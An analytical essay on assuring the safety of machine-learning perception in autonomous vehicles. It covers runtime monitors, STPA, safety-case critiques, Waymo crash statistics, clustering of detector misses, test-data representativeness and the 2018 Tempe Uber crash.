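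Dario and colleagues tested this weakness, along with a physical check, on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It made an error in 20.2% of the test images, judged by a strict standard for the position of the box around the runway. They then added three monitors. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach, the second flags images that are unusual in brightness or similar properties, and the third flags values inside the network that differ from those it produces during correct detections.

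Their results use measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), which separate the errors a monitor catches, the errors it misses and the correct outputs it rejects. The last column below follows from those figures.

| Monitor | Images with errors let through | Share of rejected images that had errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | – |
| Position and attitude | 15.6% | 22% |
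| Image properties | 16.1% | 21% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 24% |

Together the monitors catch about half the errors, but they reject 41% of all images, most of which the network had processed correctly. Rejecting the same number at random would have been only slightly worse, letting through errors on 12.0% of all images. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accept. Only the monitor of internal values is much better than chance at picking out errors. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors reject too many images for use in a safety-critical system.

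The monitor of internal values did much worse on corrupted images. With the heaviest random noise, the network made errors in 81.6% of images, and this monitor caught only 6% of those errors, compared with 20% on the original images. The noise impaired both the network and the monitor that depended on it. The monitor of image properties rejected every image with this level of noise, but caught only about 16% of the errors caused by a moderate frosted-glass blur.

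The best recent result comes from correcting the perception output instead of rejecting it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports 54 simulated driving scenarios that all ended safely when the car had perfect information. With learned perception, the car collided or left its lane in 45 of them. The method uses earlier data to estimate which true states could have produced each perception output, and it made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe. In the other 12, the true state was outside the estimated range, so the method's mathematical guarantee of safety did not apply.

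## Judging the system as a whole

Some safety researchers regard safety as a property of the whole system in use, including the people who operate it and the surroundings it works in. They therefore want most of the evidence to be about the whole system, and they think it is a mistake to start from a component's error rate or its share of a permitted failure rate.

The best known of them is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argues that new technology is changing the causes of accidents and that engineers need a new way to explain accidents. Her main point, repeated in the *STPA Handbook*, is that components can interact unsafely even when none of them has failed.

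Her MIT colleague John Thomas gives an example in *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (2017). The Airbus A320 has thrust reversers that help it stop on the runway, and software blocks them in the air. The software detected a landing by checking for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. After one unusual landing, it kept the reversers shut for nine seconds, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire.

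No part had broken, and the software worked as specified. Component tests would not have revealed the problem, because the specification was wrong for that landing. Analysts using Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), look for such cases by asking when giving or withholding each command in the system would be dangerous. Blocking the reversers is safe in the air but dangerous on a runway, so the analyst has to ask how the software could wrongly determine whether the plane is in the air.

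### Leveson's objection to safety cases

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe. She objects that people who set out to argue this will look for supporting evidence and can nearly always find some. In a 2014 message to a system-safety mailing list, she wrote that a required process avoids this confirmation bias because the developer doesn't choose what to tell the regulator. A required process does make unfavourable results harder to leave out, but her claim seems too strong because engineers who follow a prescribed hazard analysis still judge which hazards are credible.

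She also objects that safety cases can become mere paperwork. A British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. According to *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the report described a "culture of paper safety" that had displaced real safety.

Leveson's most disputed claim is that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, in a review of her paper, calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is already dangerous, and regulators may require safety cases for that reason, so the comparison proves little. But supporters have no better data. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support the York approach, concede that there is little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve.

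*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) accepts that confirmation bias and paperwork are weaknesses of current practice, and proposes that people writing a safety case look for ways in which the system may be unsafe. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has one team write its safety case and another run the tests that the case relies on, which helps, although both teams work for the company.

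### Driving models with no detector inside

Most of the methods described so far assume that the car has a separate detector. An *end-to-end* driving model instead uses a single network, trained as a whole, that takes in camera images and outputs the path and speed the car should follow. The network does not have to list nearby vehicles at any point, so engineers have no missed detections to count. They also have no component to which they can allocate a requirement such as finding 95% of stop signs within 80 metres.

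*Vision-language-action models* also take instructions in ordinary language and can describe what they are doing. In *SimLingo* (2025), Renz and colleagues present one that drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera. They report that it drives only slightly better when it writes a commentary first, and they consider it feasible to leave the commentary out. Correct commentary is therefore weak evidence of safe driving, and checking whether the model mentions a pedestrian is a poor substitute for checking a detector's output.

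In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) divide SimLingo's safety case by what the car must do. They start with a standard automotive hazard analysis and list five functions, including processing camera information properly, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They combine these with nine driving scenarios, such as overtaking or reversing, and work out what would happen in each if a function failed.

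The danger of an instruction depends on the scene. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but could be fatal if someone is standing behind the car. Yu and colleagues therefore extend the hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car obeys a safe instruction. They provide two reusable argument patterns in GSN, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Both support the top claim that, in the context of the simulator, SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.

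This structures the argument without needing a detector, but the difficult step remains. The claim that SimLingo "is able to reject dangerous instructions" includes no permitted failure rate, so a reader cannot tell whether rejecting 90% of them would be enough. One reason for accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which concerns the simulator's scoring more than harm.

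Published evidence also seems to count against the rejection claim. Renz and colleagues found that SimLingo usually follows instructions even when an expert driver would not, for example by accelerating at a red light. They treat this as correct behaviour because they wanted to see whether instructions change the driving. Yu and colleagues assume that the model is in "action mode", so the claim and the finding may apply to different settings. If so, the safety case also has to show that the car stays in the safe setting. Yu and colleagues' procedure searches the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest claims but does not search for evidence against them, which is the practice that Leveson criticizes.

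Engineers can also test the finished car, regardless of its components. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of 14 required competencies and crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe scenarios. A few thousand miles are enough to expose a system this unsafe, but showing that a system is safe takes far more driving, which only a fleet on public roads can supply.

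### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most extensive comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rate with the rate at which ordinary passenger vehicles are involved in police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and counts crashes regardless of fault.

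| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals use exact Poisson limits on those counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance but not for bias. A peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found the largest total reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The rate of such collisions causing injury was 96% below the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

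The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction in the second category ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while Austin had a 4% increase based on a small sample. Waymo (2025) says that police records in California systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. That could explain part of the smaller reduction in San Francisco, but Los Angeles, also in California, had a 71% reduction.

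Underreporting affects the injury figures too. About 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are on those measures.

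A driverless car can also crash with nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes in the federal reports involved an empty vehicle. Among the crashes Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers, 44% of those involving driverless cars with passengers, and 14% of those involving driverless cars without passengers. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes.

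If Waymo's cars had always carried passengers and injuries had risen proportionally, there would have been about 285 injury crashes instead of 183. The reduction would then be 72%, or 59% without the correction for underreporting. This is a rough estimate, because Jang's figures include other companies and end in 2024. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. That is a good reason to think empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

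Other biases are harder to quantify. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk and tired drivers, so it shows how Waymo compares with current traffic, not with an alert driver. Jang warns against using towing as a measure of severity. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, because operators retrieve cars that cannot resume driving themselves even if the damage is slight. Most other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates can't be compared in a similar way.

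### How much driving a low failure rate requires

A record with no failures supports only a limited claim about the failure rate. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *R*, the chance of seeing none over an exposure *T* is e^(−*RT*), which falls to 5% when *RT* is about 3. A team therefore needs an exposure of about 3/*R* without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *R*.

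For example, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of its cities, and it reports a 100% reduction in each.

| City | Million miles | Upper limit on serious-injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer serious crashes there than human drivers are. The Atlanta record does not rule out a rate well above the human one. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

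By the same rule, driving cannot confirm much lower rates. Confirming a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, like the one for the lane-centring system, requires about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. Waymo (2026) says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is 200,000 hours a week, so the test would take nearly 29 years. A single failure would raise the required driving to about 474 million hours.

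In principle, the count also starts again whenever the software changes. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, explaining that separating them by release would make the comparison less powerful. The combined record shows how the service has performed overall, but not how safe the latest release is.

Restarting the mileage count after each update may be practical for a comparison with human drivers. The human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a release does better. If the whole fleet used the release, it would cover that distance in less than four weeks. But a release that was only as safe as the average human driver would be involved in about three serious crashes in that time. Nobody could complete the test for 10⁻⁸ before the next update. To carry over miles from an earlier release, a developer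 has to argue that the update did not affect the relevant behaviour, which is an argument about the system's parts.

### The role of fleet data in a safety case

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses, rather than its crash record alone, to decide whether a new release is safe enough to deploy. One compares the predicted collision rate with a human benchmark, using road data and simulation. Another tests how well the car avoids collisions that other road users initiate. The first criterion is a hazard analysis that extends to the causes of hazards in individual components, so Waymo also relies on some decomposition of the system.

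Favarò and colleagues say that combining all these risks into a single figure is "not currently achievable". Senior staff weigh the twelve results together, and a Safety Board makes the decision. It can cap the fleet's mileage and introduce the release gradually, which limits the harm if the predictions are wrong. Crash data from the fleet later show whether those predictions were right. This is a sensible use of data that arrive late, but the paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider cannot check whether a particular release should have passed.

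UL 4600, the main American standard for safety cases for autonomous vehicles, would not settle that either. As quoted in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), it uses the usual definition of a safety case and also requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. It defines "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk "as determined in the safety case". The developer therefore has to state and defend a level of risk, and can use fleet data as part of the evidence.

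### Finding what to fix

Engineers who prefer to divide the system into parts reply that fleet data come too late and do not identify the part at fault. Knowing the type of crash helps only a little in finding that part. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and Jang found that in more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car is usually the one hit from behind. Either a false detection that makes the car brake suddenly or an inattentive driver behind it could cause such a crash. Jang sees no sign in the data that abrupt braking is to blame, but crash counts alone are not enough to rule it out.

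The published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it would not have revealed the problems that led to a recall in July 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve the response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes.

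According to the report, the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is the kind of perception error that a linking argument covers. The second fits Leveson's account, since a car can detect everything correctly and still enter a construction zone to avoid something else. Waymo changed both behaviours and made its cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Its engineers could make these changes only after investigating how the software had reached its decisions. With an end-to-end model, they might have had to retrain the whole network, which would have restarted the count of failure-free miles.

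## Where the views on linking disagree

Some engineers calculate crash rates from a detector's errors, while others trust only the record of the finished car. They disagree partly about measurable facts, such as whether the detector tends to miss several times in a row and whether the test images resemble those from the road. They also disagree about how much to allow for mistakes in the safety argument itself, which is much harder to measure.

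### Whether misses come in runs

For the stopped car, Salay and colleagues calculated a limit equivalent to one crash in 126 hours, assuming that misses in successive frames are independent. Suppose instead that the detector misses a given car either in all 55 frames of the approach or in none. The chance of 14 or more misses is then simply the miss rate, which is at most 6.7% in ordinary scenes and 11% in crowded ones. Weighting these by the shares of scenes gives

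0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 = 0.070.

Salay and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it uses only their published figures. Raising the pattern rate by a factor of about 700, from 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.070, raises the limit to about 5.5 crashes an hour. The car is assumed to meet about 80 stopped cars an hour, and the detector misses 7% of them. This limit is useless because it would not rule out a car that crashes every seven kilometres.

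Shorter runs of misses could be even worse, because the same number of misses would then endanger more approaches. The next table, also recalculated from the published figures, keeps the miss rates fixed and changes only how the misses are distributed.

| Distribution of the misses | Pattern rate | Crash-rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every frame | 0.0001 | 1 in 126 hours |
| 1% come from cars the detector never detects, the rest are independent | 0.0008 | 1 in 16 hours |
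| 10% come from cars the detector never detects, the rest are independent | 0.007 | 1 in 1.8 hours |
| The detector misses each car in every frame or in none | 0.070 | 5.5 an hour |
| Every approach with any misses has exactly 14 | 0.27 | 22 an hour |

Salay and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think independence is reasonable for "typical" cars, but that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Rain may disturb each measurement separately, whereas a reflective surface disturbs all of them. They therefore suggest a separate formula for unusual cars. In the second row of the table, the detector always misses about one car in 1,400, and the limit is already eight times higher. A test on 1,546 frames cannot show whether there are cars the detector always misses.

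Evidence from real detectors suggests that misses do cluster, but it is mostly indirect. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby times as "highly correlated". In one sequence from KITTI, the set of recordings also used in the stopped-car example, the detector loses a car ahead for three frames, probably because the car is far away and its dark surfaces absorb the laser light. After those three misses, a tracker that models misses as independent, at a rate of 5%, would give the car an 11% chance of existing, compared with 87.5% for a tracker that models misses as persistent.

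Motro and Ghosh then built a tracker that allows for persistent misses and tested it on recordings of 281 vehicles, with and without that feature. On a standard score that counts missed objects, false reports and confused identities, the feature raised the result from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple detector, but only from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. They suggest that the strong detector had few unexpected misses left, since the tracker already allowed for cars hidden behind other objects. This is some evidence that good detectors' misses are not heavily clustered. But the score is averaged over all vehicles, so it would hardly change if the detector never detected one car in 1,400.

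False detections seem to persist more. When the tracker also kept a record of objects that were probably false, the score rose from 81.4 to 86.6 with the strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with the simple one. Some of the gain may come from better use of the detector's confidence scores. In one recording, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a car until the viewing angle changed. The stop-sign detector would need software that ignores isolated reports, but such software cannot remove a false detection that lasts for several frames.

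Misses often cluster because their cause lasts longer than one frame. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) describes a recording of a group of people walking into a dark part of a scene. As the brightness around them falls, the software increasingly undercounts them. This is only one recording, but the errors clearly share a cause.

Some simulation researchers no longer assume that detection errors are independent over time. *PEM* (2023) models each object as switching between detected and undetected, with the chance of a switch depending on its current state, and estimates those chances from the nuScenes recordings. In an earlier simulation of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about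 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. If this holds for real cars, requirements should limit the length of those gaps rather than set a detection rate such as "detects 95% of vehicles".

None of these studies measures how often a real detector loses a stopped car for 14 frames. *nuScenes* (2019) defines a suitable measure, the "longest gap duration", which is the longest time an object goes undetected. The benchmark averages it over all objects, but a safety case needs the share of objects with a gap longer than 1.4 seconds.

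Testing whole approaches, as for the runway signs, would avoid the question of whether frames are independent. A team would need about 30,000 approaches without a dangerous run to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in 10,000 contains one. If the car really met 80 stopped cars an hour, that would take 375 hours of driving, and even ten times as much would be practical for a fleet.

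The approaches would have to differ enough to count separately. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based detectors, warns that a data set can contain fewer independent units than recorded sequences, because sequences from one drive resemble each other. The same problem could affect the stopped-car test. If its 1,479 ordinary frames came in groups of ten near-identical ones, they would provide only about as much evidence as 148 independent frames. The margin for sampling error would grow from 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points, and the calculated chance of 14 misses in an ordinary scene would rise about 65-fold, even if misses on the road were independent.

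Errors can also depend on the traffic situation. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) multiplies the overall rate of perception errors by the probability of a dangerous situation, treating the two as independent. If errors were five times as common in dangerous situations as on average, the result would be one-fifth of the true value. Salay and colleagues avoid this by measuring the miss rate on frames with a car ahead.

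The assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame matters most to engineers who calculate from single frames, whether they work up to a crash rate or down from a permitted failure rate. The York approach depends less on this assumption because a requirement can limit runs of misses directly, as one of SMIRK's did. A fleet's crash record doesn't depend on it at all, since the record already includes the effects of any clustering.

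### Whether the test data resemble the road

Even a perfect measurement of runs would apply only to conditions like those in the recordings. Burton (2022) explains why in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. A limitation in the training data or the design leaves a weakness in the model. An input called a triggering condition exposes that weakness and causes an error. If later processing does not correct the error, the system may do something unsafe. A test can reveal the weakness only if it includes the triggering condition.

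A test normally counts every input equally, so it measures the true failure rate only if its inputs occur in the same proportions as on the road. Burton says that nobody can fully know those proportions for a system as complex as a self-driving car, and therefore wants developers to combine four categories of evidence:

- direct measurements of the failure rate
- targeted tests of the model's weaknesses, including whether its errors are scattered or consecutive
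- measures that act during operation, such as plausibility checks, with the share of each kind of error that they catch
- measures taken during design, such as choosing better training data or narrowing the operating domain.

Developers repeat the cycle until the "leap of faith" from the evidence to the system's real performance is small enough. Burton offers no way to measure the leap, and the worked example, a pedestrian detector, contains no results. The advice on choosing test inputs is also hard to apply. Burton wants them to be representative and good at exposing failures, but adding rare, difficult cases makes a test less representative. Developers could correct for this by weighting each case by how often it occurs, but they don't know those frequencies.

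Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, make the weighting explicit. They divide the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, count a component's successes and failures separately in each, and weight the results by how often each situation occurs. Each estimate has an uncertainty value of 2/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of observations, so the value is 1 with no data and approaches 0 as data accumulate. If the car assigns a probability of 80% to one situation and 20% to another, each new observation counts as 0.8 of an observation in the first and 0.2 in the second.

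In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to YOLOv12, a camera-based detector, using 10,000 images from the BDD100K driving dataset. The table gives their results for detecting people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
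| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled rate describes clear daytime driving well but does not show the poor result in fog. When Herd and colleagues combine the separate estimates into one, the detection rate is again 0.653, but the uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled estimate. For bicycles, cars and trucks, it is 15 to 25 times higher.

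They treat fog at dawn or dusk as a gap in the data that calls for more testing. But the existing data on 22 people give an exact 95% interval for the detection rate of about 8% to 45%, well below the pooled 65%. The detector therefore probably has a weakness in fog, unless most of those people appeared together in a few unusual images.

Those 22 people are less than 0.1% of the total, so they barely affect the pooled rate, but a group this rare could still account for most of a calculated crash rate. A detector that misses 75% of frames will almost always miss at least 14 out of 55 frames. If a detector did as badly with stopped cars in fog, and one approach in 1,000 took place in such fog, those approaches alone would add 0.001 to the pattern rate, ten times the total that Salay and colleagues calculated.

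Dividing the data into more situations soon leaves too few people in each. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, so the 24,650 people in the test would average only 24 per situation, about as many as there were in fog. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that the method cannot account for situations nobody has listed.

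Weather and lighting may also be the wrong way to divide the data. Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that sorts images from the same collection by weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. When they tested it within the permitted conditions, it caught none of the hazardous failures to detect a stopped car. The published rates imply only about 11 such failures, so this is weak evidence, but a larger test would be worthwhile.

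Wrong labels do more damage than Herd and colleagues acknowledge. If 1% of the clear-day observations were wrongly labelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated detection rate in fog would rise from 0.25 to 0.51. This wrong estimate would also appear more certain, because under their formula uncertainty falls with every observation added, here from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues report the opposite, that uncertainty increases as mislabelled observations are added.

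Public recordings cannot show whether test data represent a product's operating domain, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* points out for KITTI and nuScenes. Salay and colleagues largely avoid this problem by defining their operating domain as the conditions in KITTI. They still have to assume that the detector misses stopped cars no more often than moving ones, because their test frames include both. That may be true of a car waiting at a junction, but a broken-down car across the lane looks quite different.

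A good test would be to use existing data to predict the detector's failure rate for each situation in a new city, and then run the detector there without letting it control the car. If the predictions held in several cities, developers would have reason to trust their choice of situations. If the predictions failed even after allowing for weather and traffic, the situations would be leaving out something important.

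The York approach probably needs representative data most, because its safety case for a component depends on the component meeting limits on a chosen data set. Engineers who calculate a crash rate also need representative data, but they can change the weights if they learn that fog is more common than they thought. A pass on a pooled detection rate can't be adjusted this way. Fleet data come from real roads, but only those where the fleet has driven.

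### Doubt about the argument itself

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term *assurance uncertainty* for a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. They adapt a four-level scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The last column below applies it to the stopped car.

| Level | What is uncertain | Stopped-car example |
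|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events that happen by chance | Whether the detector will miss the car in the next frame |
| 2 | A probability, given the evidence | The true miss rate after three misses in 67 frames |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the KITTI frames resemble those from real approaches |
| 4 | How the system and its surroundings work | Whether misses are independent, and whether the list of dangerous patterns is complete |

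A confidence interval deals with the first two levels. Using one means taking the answers at the other two as known, so a narrow interval can accompany a badly wrong argument. Burton and Herd give the example of a robustness test with a known confidence interval. If nobody can show that the test inputs are independent or that the result bears on the safety claim, the interval adds little confidence in the argument.

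The stopped car shows how much the higher levels can matter. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that misses are independent, and that otherwise the detector misses each car in every frame or in none. The average pattern rate is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.070 = 0.0008,

which is eight times the published figure. To keep this doubt from adding more than the published figure itself, the engineers would have to be about 99.86% sure of independence. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of an assumption that nobody has tested.

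Under the "sum of doubts" that Bloomfield and Rushby allow, the same 1% would be added to the confidence intervals' combined 2% chance of error, so confidence in the limit would fall only from 98% to 97%. Both calculations are correct, but the sum of doubts shows only how likely the limit is to be wrong, not the size of the error, which could be a factor of 700 if the independence assumption fails.

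One objection is that the 1% is invented. Burton and Herd would probably agree, since they think reliable numbers are impossible at the fourth level and rely on qualitative judgement there. They also point out that methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument depend on subjective numbers. But leaving the doubt out of the calculation amounts to setting it to zero, which is also a judgement and a less plausible one. It is better to calculate the limit under each credible assumption and show all the results, so that a reviewer can see which assumptions matter.

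The uncertainty value in CUBICS does not solve this problem, because it depends only on the number of observations. After 4,242 observations in clear daylight, it is 0.0005 whether the images come from the right city or the wrong one.

Burton and Herd look for doubts that no interval covers by examining three kinds of assertion in an argument: that its context is right, that its evidence is sound and that its conclusions follow. One of their examples is a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. The context includes a definition of "unlike", which is hard to write when nobody can fully define a pedestrian. The evidence is weak because unfamiliar inputs are rare. The inference is doubtful because these inputs may not cause most of the model's errors. Burton and Herd suggest tests with artificial images and experiments to find out how often unfamiliar inputs lead to errors.

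Changing the requirement is sometimes the best way to remove a doubt. If developers cannot define a pedestrian, they can require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. They can also start in a restricted environment and relax the restrictions as they gather evidence from operation. Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible if either the task or the model is well understood. If the environment, the task and the model are all highly uncertain, they consider such an argument "not conceivable" with current methods.

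That conclusion may be too pessimistic for systems that can build up a long record under restrictions, as driverless taxis have done. Such a record would show that the system turned out to be safe, but not that the original argument was sound. Judging the arguments would require comparing many of them with what happened later. If developers state limits with 98% confidence, the true rate should be above the limit in about one case in 50. If it is above the limit in more than one case in five, the arguments leave out some of the uncertainty.

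This disagreement matters most to engineers who rely on monitors, because their safety case depends on there being no gap between the component, the monitor and the recovery action. A confidence interval for the monitor's miss rate does not account for dangers that nobody designed the monitor to detect.

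## How safety and efficiency conflict in operation

Even if developers knew every failure rate exactly, they would have to choose a car's settings, and most settings reduce one kind of error or delay by increasing another. A detector with a higher minimum confidence score reports fewer phantoms (objects that don't exist) but misses more real objects. A tracker with a long memory keeps a vehicle on record while the detector briefly loses it, but also retains phantoms. A longer following distance gives a car more time to brake, but fewer cars fit on the road. At 40 km/h, a lane of cars 4.5 metres long carries about 2,560 cars an hour if they drive one second apart, and about 1,500 at two seconds apart.

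In the pedestrian-braking system SMIRK, the monitor added nine missed pedestrians for each false detection it removed. That might be a reasonable choice if needless braking were much worse than a miss, but somebody should make the choice deliberately. Borg and colleagues found that the formula they used to choose between trained models already contained such decisions, and they advise the whole project team to agree on the formula.

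### Shortening a tracker's memory

In the stopped-car example, the tracker described by Salay and colleagues drops a vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. Suppose the developers shorten the tracker's memory to five frames because the car keeps braking for phantoms. A phantom that appears in a single frame then disappears after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.9, but 10 misses among the 55 frames of an approach are enough for a crash, instead of 14.

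Salay and colleagues do not consider this change, but their published figures are enough to calculate its effect. The table keeps their limits on the miss rate and their assumption that misses are independent.

| Tracker memory | Time a one-frame phantom lasts | Misses that suffice for a crash | Crash-rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 frames | 1.2 s | 17 | 1 in 5,200 hours |
| 9 frames (published) | 0.9 s | 14 | 1 in 126 hours |
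| 7 frames | 0.7 s | 12 | 1 in 14 hours |
| 5 frames | 0.5 s | 10 | 1 in 2 hours |

Shortening the memory from nine frames to five raises the limit about 64-fold and brings little benefit. If a one-frame phantom triggers emergency braking, the car slows from 40 km/h to about 31 km/h with nine frames and about 35 km/h with five. It then speeds up again, having lost 0.2 seconds with nine frames or 0.06 seconds with five. A driver behind who did not react would end up 2.3 metres closer with nine frames and 0.7 metres closer with five. Passengers would notice the difference, but it seems too small to justify a 64-fold increase in the limit. Phantoms that last for many frames do more harm, and dropping them 0.4 seconds sooner helps only a little.

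The factor of 64 depends on misses being independent. If the detector misses each car in every frame or in none, the length of the tracker's memory makes no difference, because the tracker can only retain cars that the detector has found. If misses are independent but only an unbroken run of them can cause a crash, the risk is tiny with either setting, but several thousand times higher with the shorter memory. The difference in safety between the two settings depends on how often the detector loses a car for 10 to 13 frames in a row, because the longer memory makes such gaps harmless and the shorter one may not.

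Lowering the speed limit is a much better trade. At 30 km/h the car needs 41 frames to stop instead of 55, so the detector has fewer chances to miss. With the original memory, and still counting 14 misses as a crash, the limit on the crash rate falls to one crash in about 4,900 hours. However, the car takes 60 seconds instead of 45 to cover the 500 metres between intersections. The lower speed would not make up for the shorter memory, because a car with both changes would have a limit of one crash in 21 hours, six times worse than the original design.

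### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that Uber had chosen several settings to keep the car from reacting to false alarms.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it was too late to steer around her.

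At that point the software withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that the system could check the hazard, or the human operator could take over, before the car did anything extreme. The company told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The software was designed to brake hard after the delay only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Hard braking could not do that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

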